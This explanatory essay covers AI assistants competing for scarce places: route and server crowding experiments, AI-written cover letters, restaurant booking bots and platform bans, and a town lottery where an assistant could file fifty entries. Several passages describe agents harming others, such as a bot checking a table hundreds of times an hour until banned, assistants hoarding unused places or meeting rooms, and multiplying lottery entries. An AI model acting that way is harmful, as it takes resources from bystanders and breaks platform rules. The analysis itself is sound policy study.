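Every agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and saw its own routes and travel times from the previous five days. The researchers varied the message that all the agents received each morning, and tested each version in ten runs of 60 rounds.

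| Morning message | Typical average journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the tip alone, they split almost evenly. Adding one sentence of warning put about 96 per cent of them on the same road. They avoided the emptier road, apparently because each expected the others to go there. When the researchers extended these runs to 100 rounds, the agents still had not spread out.

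Better reasoning could reduce this waste in a way that it could not in Lena and Tom's contest. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Lena and Tom have no such opportunity, because each is already doing the best they can given what the other does.

Reasoning helped some models and not others. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering, the average journey after the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running on a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even when they received the tip without the warning. The warning also led Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents to avoid the recommended road more, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their journeys, respectively. The instructions in every version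 asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

### People take the road the agents avoid

Ezaki and colleagues also paid 240 people to play the game in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter journeys. The average journey was 62 minutes, whether people saw yesterday's times or the tip with the warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so they filled both roads without agreeing to.

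The researchers then put another 240 people into mixed groups of 20, each with 5, 10 or 15 agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning.

| Group | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | Average for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

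With 15 agents in the group, 91 per cent of people's choices were for the road that the agents avoided. People do not seem to have worked out how many agents they were playing with. Their average guess was between 63 and 69 per cent of the group, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. They may have learned only that one road was usually faster.

The people who chose for themselves did better here, unlike the person without an assistant in the contest. They did better because the agents had become predictable, as Ruth did in matching pennies when she always played heads. The agents in the experiment had no clients, but any clients would have had longer journeys than the people who chose for themselves. The group's average alone would have hidden this difference.

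### Why copies crowd together

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues tested whether language models can choose alike or differently as the situation requires. They asked people and 16 models to name things such as a letter or a city. When the task rewarded matching answers, two copies of the same model matched 72 per cent of the time and two people 31 per cent. When it rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time and people 3.5 per cent.

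The models often gave correct reasons for picking something obscure, but copies of the same model tended to pick the same obscure thing. Pairing different models reduced the problem, as did asking a model to list many answers and choose one at random. But more randomness made it harder for copies to match when that was the aim, so one setting will not suit every task.

The same difficulty can leave new capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated two servers that process jobs. Server A had failed and then recovered, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, two models that weren't told a failed server could recover made 1,152 choices and never tried A. After a short explanation that A might recover, many agents tried it, though the number depended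 on the report's layout.

Correct information did not prevent crowding either. In a later test, nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so at most eight of the nine jobs could finish. All the agents saw a correct record that A had just processed a job. Four of the five models then sent nearly every request to A, so about six jobs finished and B stood idle. An agent that joined eight others at A had a two in three chance of success, but would have been certain to succeed at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B, and fewer than five jobs finished on average.

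Agents with the same instructions and the same information have the same probability of choosing A. If that probability is about 0.74, chance alone spreads them fairly well and 7.4 jobs finish on average, but if it is 1, they all choose A and collide. Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna how many agents were competing did not reliably spread them out.

Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction about what to do with it, raised the average number of finished jobs from 6 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol finished only 5.1 jobs, because whole groups reacted in the same way. Haiku ignored the numbers and kept choosing A. But when a rule used the numbers to assign every agent a server, Haiku and Sol both finished about 7.5 jobs. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinator could do better still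 by assigning each job in turn, but they have not tested one.

### How much harm does thinking alike do?

Crowding may not last if something in the market discourages it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) finds that AI agents acting for shippers in a simulated freight market crowd into the same choices on the first day. Whether they continue depends on how prices, capacities and ratings respond, not on the models. A carrier that raises its price when it is busy gives some shippers a reason to leave. But such a reason does not always work, since agents on the two roads stayed even though long journeys gave them a good reason to leave every day.

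*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) also gives a theoretical limit to the damage in one setting, where firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can follow a ranking from a shared algorithm or from its own adviser. Earlier work had shown that every firm may prefer the shared algorithm because it is more accurate, even though the firms would hire better people overall if they used separate advisers, whose mistakes differ.

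Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best achievable total if, roughly, each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. This is reassuring about the worst case, but it does not rule out firms losing up to half the possible value. The result also counts only what firms gain, not what happens to a good candidate whom every firm passes over because the shared algorithm ranks them too low.

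If there are exactly as many candidates as firms, everyone gets hired and the total quality of the hires is the same whatever advice the firms use. The advice can only change which firm gets whom, so one firm can get a better candidate only if another gets a worse one.

### The ratio of capacity to population

How much these mistakes matter depends on how scarce the resource is. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a resource. Capacity ranged from one to six units, and the system overloaded when requests exceeded it.

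Johnson compared five kinds of group, ranging from simple agents that chose at random to different models that learned from results and formed factions. The simplest group overloaded the system least when capacity was below about half the number of agents, while the most sophisticated groups almost never overloaded it when capacity was well above half. The threshold was about the same with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson therefore suggests that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should use identical simple software, but seven sharing five chargers should use different models that can learn.

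Johnson set the simple agents' chance of making a request to the ratio of capacity to population, while the other agents did not know the capacity. Some of the simple agents' advantage may therefore come from this information rather than from their simplicity. The same setting would still allow some overload. If seven agents each ask for one of two units with a probability of two in seven, more than two will ask in about a third of rounds.

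Some agents in a sophisticated group won 84 per cent of the time when there was only one unit of the resource, although the system overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds. An agent also won if it held back when the system overloaded, so these agents must have won that way in at least three-quarters of rounds. Their win rate therefore reflects how well they predicted the crowd rather than how often they got the resource.

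Larger models do not necessarily solve the problem. In a similar game, Mori and Johnson (*Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, 2026) found that agents often did worse than if they had tossed coins, and that more capable agents increased the failure rate.

### Bargains that help both sides

One person's assistant can also help the person on the other side of a trade. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Only one player can hold a given chip, so the chips are rivalrous, but each colour is worth different amounts to different players. If red chips are worth more to one player and green chips more to another, both can gain from a swap.

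Each participant played three games. In one, an AI adviser proposed moves that the player could change. In another, an AI coach commented on the player's own plan. In the third, an AI delegate could make a move for the player. Players decided each turn whether to use the AI's help.

In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 54 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the adviser and coach made little difference. People often ignored or toned down the adviser's suggestions, preferring smaller swaps. Yet 44 per cent said they would choose the adviser for another game, and only 19 per cent said they would choose the delegate.

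In games where the delegate was available, players who never used it to propose a trade gained about a fifth more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than those who did use it. The delegates may have offered them better trades, but skilled bargainers may also have been more likely to play for themselves. Players who didn't use the adviser gained nothing extra, although the adviser's accepted trades were about as good as the delegate's. Neither the delegate's effect on groups nor the benefit to non-users remained statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

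The experiment is therefore weak evidence that delegates help the people they bargain with, but it clearly shows why they could. Lena and Tom want the same prize and have nothing to exchange. If Tom would rather have something Lena can give him, such as money or first choice next time, their assistants could arrange a deal that leaves both better off.

### Which losses come from scarcity?

We can separate the causes by asking what a planner who knew everyone's needs could achieve with the same resources. Any shortfall that would remain under the planner is due to scarcity. The rest is waste, which better arrangements could reduce.

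| Case | What the planner could not avoid | What went wrong in addition | What reduced the additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 188 of 288 million tokens requested in one scenario are not available | Poor coordination: Opus 5 teams got 30% of the best possible value | A team lead |
| Two roads | Everyone takes 60 minutes, not 20 | Thinking alike: 35 more minutes after the warning | Warning only some of the agents |
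| Two servers | One of nine jobs does not finish | Thinking alike: two more jobs do not finish | Different random numbers, for some models |
| One prize | One of two rivals goes without | Positional competition: together they spend half the prize's value | An agreement that both would have to keep |

Something can be a limit in Hirsch's sense only if the planner could not avoid it and nobody can add capacity. For example, nobody can add a second first prize, whereas a company that needs more computing can buy it.

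The effort in the contest is harder to classify. Scarcity does not make it strictly necessary, because a planner could avoid it by drawing lots. But sharing information or using different models would not remove the temptation to put in more effort than a rival who holds back.

More capacity can also make the other two problems, poor coordination and thinking alike, harmless. When Ezaki and colleagues used six jobs instead of nine, all the agents could choose server A and every job still finished. Nobody can create such slack for a good in fixed supply, so both problems keep wasting places that somebody could have used.

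## What has happened where AI assistants already compete for jobs, tables and tickets?

AI assistants already write job applications and book restaurant tables for their users. The evidence on applications is fairly strong, because a hiring website gave researchers the records of millions of them. Most of the evidence on tables, flights and tickets comes from news reports and companies with something to gain. As far as anyone has reported, none of these assistants maximizes empowerment. They carry out requests, such as finding a table for Friday, so we can learn more from these cases about assistants that serve a known goal than about assistants that widen their users' options.

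### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A tailored cover letter used to be a signal in Spence's sense, because it took some effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal once AI could write the letter. They used data from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs and applicants each submit a price and a brief letter. The data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

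Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each letter on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task. A letter that was nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, when the average applicant asked for $149. Employers had good reason to value higher-scoring letters, since workers who put in more effort wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to complete the job.

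Once AI was widely used, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored letter, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the job. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

The table compares the two periods. The later figure for time comes only from jobs posted from late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
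| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a letter | 89 words | 111 words |
| Average time per application | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Average winning price | $113 | $108 |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire (before = 100) | 100 | 97 |
| Chance that an application succeeded (before = 100) | 100 | 45 |

Each application took less time after ChatGPT, but applicants sent so many more that their total time probably rose. Multiplying the averages suggests that it went from about 43 minutes per job to 68. An employer who read every letter would have read about 2,600 words before ChatGPT and 6,900 afterwards, for a job that paid little more than $100. The extra writing did not lead employers to fill a larger share of jobs.

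AI may not be the main reason for the crowding. The average worker sent 23 per cent more applications, while the number of workers per job rose by about three-quarters. Some of the additional workers may have come because letters were easier to write, but others may have come for unrelated reasons.

Employers also have little time to choose. Galdin says employers on the site get around 60 applications within a few minutes (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*). Jobs in general sometimes draw 250 or more candidates, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*.

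### Who gained and who lost

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it without letters.

In the model, a worker at the 80th percentile of ability was worth $97 more to employers than one at the 20th. But ratings and other visible facts about workers explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Without letters, employers therefore relied more on price, which hurt more able workers because they tended to charge more. The most able fifth of workers got 19 per cent fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14 per cent more.

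Pay fell by 5 per cent. Workers as a group were 4 per cent worse off, even though they no longer had to write letters. Employers were slightly better off, by less than 1 per cent, because lower pay more than made up for hiring weaker workers. The combined benefit to workers and employers fell by 1 per cent.

These letters took only a minute or two each, so doing without them saved little effort, and employers lost useful information. The result could be different for a signal that takes years of study.

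The simulation is weaker evidence than the change in how employers treated letters, because it shows what would happen if letters became useless and nothing else changed. The average winning price in the real market fell by about 5 per cent, close to the simulated fall in pay, but AI may also have lowered prices by making coding quicker.

### Did applicants with help displace others?

In an earlier experiment with a simpler kind of help, Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market (*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*). They offered a randomly chosen group a program that pointed out common errors in their résumés and suggested corrections. That group wrote better résumés and was more likely to find work, and the weakest writers' résumés improved most.

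Comparing people with and without help does not show how many jobs the help created, because both groups compete in the same market. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs and half of them have help. If six jobs go to people with help and four to people without, the helped group gets 50 per cent more jobs, but there are still only ten. Better résumés might help employers fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. Researchers could test this by offering help to different shares of applicants in separate markets and comparing the total number of hires.

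Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that workers with access to Freelancer.com's AI tool tailored their cover letters more closely to the job and heard back from employers more often. Weaker writers again improved most. But employers did not fill a larger share of the coding jobs that Galdin and Silbert studied, so any extra jobs these workers won probably came at other applicants' expense.

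Like Lena and Tom's assistants, an AI tool can therefore help each user without helping applicants as a group. It also makes letters less useful to employers.

*Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved job applicants' letters, especially the weaker ones, but did not get them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

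AI could also make some signals more informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview with empiricrafting, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that the effect depends on which applicants AI helps most. If it improves weak applicants' letters most, employers find it harder to tell applicants apart. If skilled applicants get more out of AI, the gap between good and bad letters may widen. The studies of letters and résumés mostly found that weak writers improved more, which makes the first outcome more likely for this kind of writing.

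### Tables that disappear in 90 seconds

Popular restaurants often don't charge extra for tables in high demand, so the tables go to whoever books first. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, describes trying to book a San Francisco restaurant on the website OpenTable the moment new reservations opened. A month of tables was gone in about 90 seconds. Barmann suspects bots, but the restaurant could also have filled up that fast if enough people were waiting to book.

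In the same article, the co-owner of a New York restaurant says that AI bookings are the most likely to be canceled and contain the most mistakes, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. That mistake takes up three extra seats without benefiting the user.

We would expect the cancellations if assistants held tables that their users might not want, just as an assistant that maximized Nora's empowerment would hold tennis courts. But they could also come from errors, or from people finding it easier to cancel a booking they did not make themselves, and one owner's impression is not enough evidence to determine the cause.

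Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can book tables, in Britain on 24 November 2026. Within a week, Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) described restaurants' difficulties with automated phone and online requests, and reported that nobody had published comprehensive figures on the scale of the problem.

*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes a call to Dave Strauss, who co-owns the French restaurant Bouchon Racine and answers its phone every day from 11 a.m. Strauss asked a realistic caller whether it was a bot. It said yes, and he told it never to call again. According to Business Quarter, some restaurants are reconsidering how much they rely on online booking. If they stop using it, diners without an assistant will also lose a convenient way to book.

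### Does a faster assistant win?

In August 2026, the restaurant booking service Resy banned a user whose AI agent had checked for a table at one New York restaurant "hundreds of times every hour of the day". Jackson (2026) reports the case in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* and adds that so much checking would probably require a premium AI subscription.

A short calculation shows how much speed could matter. Suppose a table becomes free at a random moment. One assistant checks every $t$ seconds and a slower rival every $T$ seconds, and their timing is unrelated. The faster one then gets the table with probability

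$$1-\frac{t}{2T}.$$

An assistant that checks a website every 12 seconds would win 95 per cent of the time against one that checks every two minutes, and more than 99 per cent of the time against a person who checks every 15 minutes. If both rivals checked ten times as often, their chances would stay the same, but the website would have to handle ten times as many requests.

Better assistants may matter less for job applications. Freelancer.com offered its AI tool only to workers on certain paid plans, and by October 2025 the cheapest plan that included it cost $10 a month. Cui and colleagues found that workers with access got more replies from employers, which suggests that paying for an assistant can bring an advantage. But weaker writers' letters improved most, so the tool also narrowed the existing gap between weaker and stronger writers.

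This evidence about unequal assistants is indirect, because it compares people who had a tool with people who did not. A direct test would randomly assign faster or slower assistants to similar people and count who got the tables or jobs.

### What the laws on tickets and reservations cover

The main American law on ticket bots, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, forbids people to get around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order in which people buy. It also restricts the sale of tickets obtained this way.

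The Act does not ban automated buying itself. An assistant that waits in the online queue and buys two tickets when the limit is four has not got around any limit, even if thousands of other fans' assistants do the same. Even though the law can stop one buyer from taking hundreds of seats, it does not create enough seats for everyone who wants one.

The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the Act in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. The cases show that the government can punish large resellers, but they do not show that ordinary fans now get more tickets.

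New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act of 2024 addresses a similar problem by prohibiting websites and apps from listing or selling reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. According to the National Restaurant Association's *3rd party reservations unappetizing to restaurants and customers* (2025), almost 15 per cent of diners in a survey said that a third-party website had charged them for a reservation.

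An AI assistant that books a table for its own user differs from a website that sells the table to a stranger. Jackson asks whether the new booking apps are legal. Even if they are, other diners can lose the table, because a law against resale does not limit how fast an assistant can book.

### Fair access or control over customers?

Companies have also made their own rules. Rules that limit how much anyone can take, or how fast, are more likely to protect fair access than rules that limit who may deal with the customer, which may mainly protect the company's business.

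Faisal reports that Resy banned bots after agents swarmed restaurants on its platform. Yet Resy also lets diners book inside ChatGPT and, according to Anthropic's *Resy* page, through Claude. Resy may have a good reason to treat approved assistants differently from other bots, since it can limit how often an approved assistant checks for tables. But it also gets to choose which AI companies can reach its diners.

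Google connected its Gemini assistant to Ticketmaster and OpenTable in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Merchant-Neutral Action Network*.

United Airlines went further in November 2026 by banning AI agents from booking or changing tickets. The new contract terms, quoted by Schlappig (2026) in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, cover agents that search for flights and apply even if the passenger approves everything the agent does. United may cancel a reservation that breaks the rule, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*.

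United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives security and safety as the reasons for the restriction. A customer who shares a password with an assistant may expose private information, and the assistant may buy something by mistake. At check-in, a person has to confirm that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives.

These concerns are real but have little to do with fair access. An airline can raise its fares when many people want the same flight, so a fast assistant has less of an advantage in booking flights than in booking restaurant tables. Speed could still matter for the few cheapest seats. The security argument is stronger for an assistant that logs in to a customer's account than for one that only compares fares.

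Cross also reports a commercial reason. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline doesn't want a new intermediary between itself and its customers. A senior United executive told Aviation Week, in *AI: Airline Retailing Friend Or Foe?*, that AI's effect on airline sales depends on who controls it. United says leading banks and retailers have restricted agents too.

The table compares the four rules.

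| Rule | What it restricts | Protection of fair access | Protection of the company's hold on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOTS Act | Getting around ticket sellers' limits and queues | Strong on paper, if the seller's limits are fair | Weak: fans may still use an assistant that keeps to the limits |
| New York's reservation law | Offering tables without the restaurant's agreement | Partial: it discourages resale but not fast booking | Partial: restaurants decide who may offer their tables |
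| Resy's ban on bots | Assistants that Resy has not approved | Probably some: it should reduce constant checking | Strong: Resy chooses its partners |
| United's ban | Unauthorized assistants, even for searches | Little | Strong: customers must deal with United or sellers it accepts |

British regulators have concentrated on protecting the people who use assistants. Business Quarter reports that the Competition and Markets Authority got Meta to change Muse's terms before launch, and that the regulator expects companies to give users meaningful control over how much an assistant does by itself. The Information Commissioner's Office has reminded Meta of its duties towards people who do not use Muse but whose personal data it may handle. These measures do not help diners who cannot get a table because other people's assistants have taken them all.

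## What should an assistant do when its user can gain only at others' expense?

A town offers ten free places on a course that trains electricians. A hundred residents want one, and each has an AI assistant. The town draws entries at random, one at a time, and discards a winner's other entries. It has not limited how many entries a person may file, because nobody used to bother filling in the form more than once.

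One of the hundred is Priya, whose assistant could file one entry for her or fifty.

| Who files what | Priya's chance | Each other person's chance | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone files 1 | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Priya files 50, the others 1 | 98.6% | 9.1% | 149 |
| Priya files 1, the others 50 | 0.2% | 10.1% | 4,951 |
| Everyone files 50 | 10% | 10% | 5,000 |

If only Priya files 50 entries, her chance rises by about 89 percentage points. The other 99 people each lose less than one point, but together they lose as much as she gains. An assistant that checked for serious harm to any particular person would find none.

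Each assistant improves its user's chance by filing 50 entries, whatever the others do. If they all do this, each user's chance returns to 10 per cent and the town must process 5,000 forms.

### Should it compete as a lawyer does?

Someone who values loyalty would tell the assistant to file all 50, since the rules allow it. A defence lawyer argues for a client without asking whether the client deserves to win. The other side has its own lawyer, a judge makes both follow the rules, and the court is more likely to hear everything relevant if each lawyer argues one side as well as possible.

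People can also speak freely to an assistant that is loyal to them. Priya might not tell her assistant how badly she needs the training if the assistant could decide that a stranger needs it more. And if assistants refused to help people compete, those who already write well or have useful contacts would keep their advantage.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Applbaum found this kind of defence weaker than many professionals suppose. One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the revolutionaries who had the king beheaded. Sanson was killing people, even if he was also doing an executioner's job. Likewise, a lawyer who deliberately leads a jury to believe something false is deceiving them, whatever the profession calls it. For Applbaum, having a role is not enough to justify treating others in ways that would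 otherwise be wrong. The people treated this way also need some reason to accept the practice.

People who lose lawsuits may have a reason to accept that their opponents had loyal lawyers, because they too may need one someday. The other 99 residents have no similar reason to accept multiple entries. If everybody files 50, each has the same chance as before.

Joseph Heath argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that society lets companies take one another's customers because their rivalry keeps prices down and gives buyers what they want. Companies may therefore undercut each other, but they should not profit from pollution or from misleading customers, even where the law doesn't forbid it. Those tactics win sales without producing the benefits that justify the competition.

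By this standard, the assistant may teach Priya wiring if the town selects people with a wiring test. She then outranks others, but her future customers also get better work. Filing 50 entries benefits no one else. Heath's argument therefore supports a competitive assistant in some contests but not others, even when the rules allow the same behavior in both.

The comparison with lawyers also has a practical weakness, because a law firm cannot normally represent both sides in a lawsuit, but one AI company may serve most of the 100 residents. Suppose it serves 80 of them and files 50 entries for each, while the other 20 people file one each. Its users' chances rise only from 10 to about 12.4 per cent, because few outsiders are left to take places from. If it serves all 100 and files 50 entries for each, their chances stay at 10 per cent.

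### Should it hold back?

A more restrained assistant would refuse to do things that help its user only slightly but harm others a lot, such as holding places that the user will probably not need.

Suppose Priya wins a place on a course, then accepts a job in another town. Her assistant could keep the place until the course begins in case the job falls through, which has a 1 in 20 chance of happening, but by then it will be too late for anyone else to take the place. If a place is worth 100 to whoever uses it, keeping it is worth 5 to Priya, while giving it up now is worth 100 to the next person on the waiting list.

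Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in the workplace. An assistant might repeatedly reserve scarce meeting rooms for a manager, making it harder for the rest of the team to organize their own work. The assistant can do this without intending harm, because it may treat the team's lost flexibility as part of its surroundings.

The usual objection is that an assistant that shows restraint alone only handicaps its own user, and in the draw this is correct. If the other assistants file 50 entries each and Priya's assistant files only one, her chance falls from 10 to 0.2 per cent, while each other user's chance rises by a tenth of a percentage point. There are still ten winners and nearly 5,000 forms.

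Restraint by a whole company does not help much. Suppose its assistants serve 60 of the 100 residents and file one entry for each, while the other 40 residents file 50 each. Each of the company's users then has about a 0.5 per cent chance, and each of the others has about 24 per cent. The company's users would have a good reason to switch to another company.

The objection is much weaker when the assistant is holding an unused place. If Priya's assistant gives it up, one more person can take the course, whatever the other assistants do, whereas her restraint in the draw only changes who gets a place. Even if three out of four people on the waiting list would be as unlikely to use the place as Priya, giving it up is worth about 29 on average, compared with 5 for keeping it.

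### Should the town change the rules?

If everyone is filing 50 entries, the town can limit each person to one without making anybody worse off, because each resident still has a 10 per cent chance. If a clerk takes a minute to check each form, checking them all takes less than two hours instead of 83. The town loses nothing useful by cutting the extra forms, whereas a limit on education may leave people with fewer skills.

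But if Priya is the only person filing 50 entries, the limit lowers her chance of winning by 89 percentage points. So people with the best assistants have a reason to oppose it until everyone else catches up.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of markets with AI agents, expect this kind of problem to become common. An agent makes it very easy to send messages, make offers and apply for jobs, so it may be rational for each user to have it do so in large numbers. The researchers expect platforms to respond by charging for such actions or limiting them.

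In the draw, a limit on entries would work better than a fee. In Tullock's contest, the price of effort does not affect how much people spend in total. If the same holds here, doubling the entry fee would halve the number of entries without changing what residents spend in total. The town would at least receive the money, but poorer residents might be able to afford fewer entries than richer ones.

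A limit works only if the town can tell people apart. Shahidi and colleagues discuss the "Sybil attack", in which one person poses as many. Requiring people to log in is not enough, because someone banned from a website can open another account. A stronger method is to check that each account belongs to a different person. The World Foundation does this by scanning irises, but such a system is of little use until many people join. For a local course, proof of address might be enough.

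### A draw, an auction, a queue or a test?

The town could also allocate the places differently. Suppose 20 keen residents value a place at 100 and the other 80 value one at 50. All have the same income, and each would pay 10 to avoid an hour of waiting. Suppose also that the work of the ten best applicants would be worth 30 more per person to their future customers than the work of ten people chosen at random.

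| Rule | Who gets the places | Value produced | Used up in competing | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw, one entry each | Anyone, with equal chances | 600 | Almost nothing | 600 |
| Auction | Keen people | 1,000 | Almost nothing | 1,000 |
| Queue, people wait in person | Keen people | 1,000 | Nearly 1,000 in time | Almost nothing |
| Queue, equally fast assistants wait | In effect, anyone | 600 | Some computing | Just under 600 |
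| Test, preparation costs each person 2 | The best applicants | 900 | 200 | 700 |
| Test, preparation costs each person 9 | The best applicants | 900 | 900 | Nothing |

In the auction, 20 keen people bid for ten places, so the price rises to about 100. The winners gain almost nothing after paying, but the town receives 1,000. If it shares the money equally, each resident gets 10. In the draw, the chance of a place is worth 10 on average to each keen person and 5 to everyone else. The auction with shared proceeds is therefore at least as good for everybody.

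That result depends on equal incomes. If incomes differ, places may go to richer people who want them less, as homes did in the model of the superstar town.

In the queue, keen people arrive up to ten hours early, and the time they spend waiting is worth almost as much to them as the places. Waiting through an assistant takes almost none of the user's time, so all 100 join as soon as booking opens. If the assistants are equally fast, the queue becomes a lottery. Otherwise, the places tend to go to the users with the fastest assistants, as with restaurant tables.

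The test produces 300 more than the draw because it selects better electricians. But 100 people prepare for it, so the test is worth holding only if preparation costs each of them less than 3. These figures assume that the best applicants are no more eager than the rest and that preparation teaches them nothing useful. The town could reduce preparation by setting a pass mark and holding a draw among those who reach it, since nobody would then gain by preparing beyond that mark.

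Shahidi and colleagues also argue that AI agents make certain more elaborate rules practical, because they make it easier to find out what people want. The town could ask each assistant how much its user values this course compared with similar ones elsewhere, but a loyal assistant would have an incentive to exaggerate. One solution would be to give each resident a fixed number of points to divide among all the town's courses, so that bidding high for one would leave fewer for the others.

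### Can designers build in concern for others?

Designers could instead change what the assistant maximizes. Yang and colleagues mention an objective of the form

$$J_U+\lambda J_B,$$

where $J_U$ measures the user's empowerment, $J_B$ measures the bystander's, and $\lambda$ is the weight the bystander receives. The same formula can be applied to people's chances of getting a place.

If Priya's assistant files 50 entries, she gains 88.6 percentage points and the others lose 88.6 in total, so the weighted gain is $88.6(1-\lambda)$, which is positive for every weight $\lambda$ below 1. Even if strangers count for nine tenths as much as Priya, the assistant files 50 entries unless they are expensive. The weighted gain is zero only at a weight of 1, when the assistant gives Priya's interests no more weight than those of anyone else in town.

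The assistant needs much less concern for others to give up an unused place. If it keeps the place, Priya gains 5 and somebody else loses 100, so it will give the place up if it puts any weight above 0.05 on other people's interests. A modest weight can therefore prevent hoarding while leaving the assistant fairly loyal, but it does little to reduce competition when one side gains exactly what the others lose.

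Measuring empowerment instead of chances of winning makes the problem worse. If everyone files one entry, each person's choice of whether to enter gives them about 0.055 bits of empowerment. If Priya files 50 and everyone else still files one, she has 0.95 bits and the others have 0.050 each. The total rises from 5.48 to 5.87 bits because empowerment gives extra weight to near-certainty. An assistant that maximized the sum, with equal weight for everyone, would file the 50 entries. In Yang and colleagues' grids, the joint objective often helped the bystander, but the goals there were not rivalrous.

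Other researchers have proposed penalizing an AI system for making outcomes unreachable. Yang and colleagues point out that this penalty can miss a loss of influence over an outcome that remains possible. In the draw, each of the 99 rivals can still get a place, but with a smaller chance.

Another approach is to leave positional gains out of what the assistant maximizes. Taken literally, this would stop it from entering Priya, because even one entry lowers everyone else's chance from 10.1 to 10 per cent. Designers therefore need a baseline that allows each user a fair try.

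An assistant could use as a baseline what its user would get if every assistant did the same thing. Suppose an entry costs 0.05 in computing and a place is worth 100. If everyone files one entry, each user can expect 9.95 after costs. If everyone files 50, each can expect 7.50, so the assistant files one. The assistant would still teach Priya wiring, because she would know more about it even if all her rivals learned it too. But if the other assistants don't follow the same principle, her chance in the draw is again 0.2 per cent, so the approach works best alongside a limit that binds everyone.

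### What would the assistant have to know?

Suppose the town uses a test, and ten hours of tutoring from Priya's assistant raise her chance from 10 to 15 per cent. Those five percentage points come out of other applicants' chances. Whether the tutoring also does any good depends on what happens later.

If the course covers the same material in its first week, the tutoring gained her only a better rank. If she fails to get a place but uses what she learned in another job, the tutoring gave her more than a better rank. If the town opens a second class because so many applicants did well, the number of places was not fixed. The assistant could not distinguish these cases by looking at the lessons, which would be the same in each. It would need to know what the course teaches, how many people are applying, and whether the town can add places.

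To weigh the losses of other applicants, the assistant would also need to know how much they want the course and what else they could do. Yang and colleagues note that an assistant often does not know bystanders' aims, which can vary widely. The assistant does not talk to these strangers, and even its own user is not easy to understand. According to Shahidi and colleagues, people cannot fully describe their preferences, and an agent may misinterpret what they do say.

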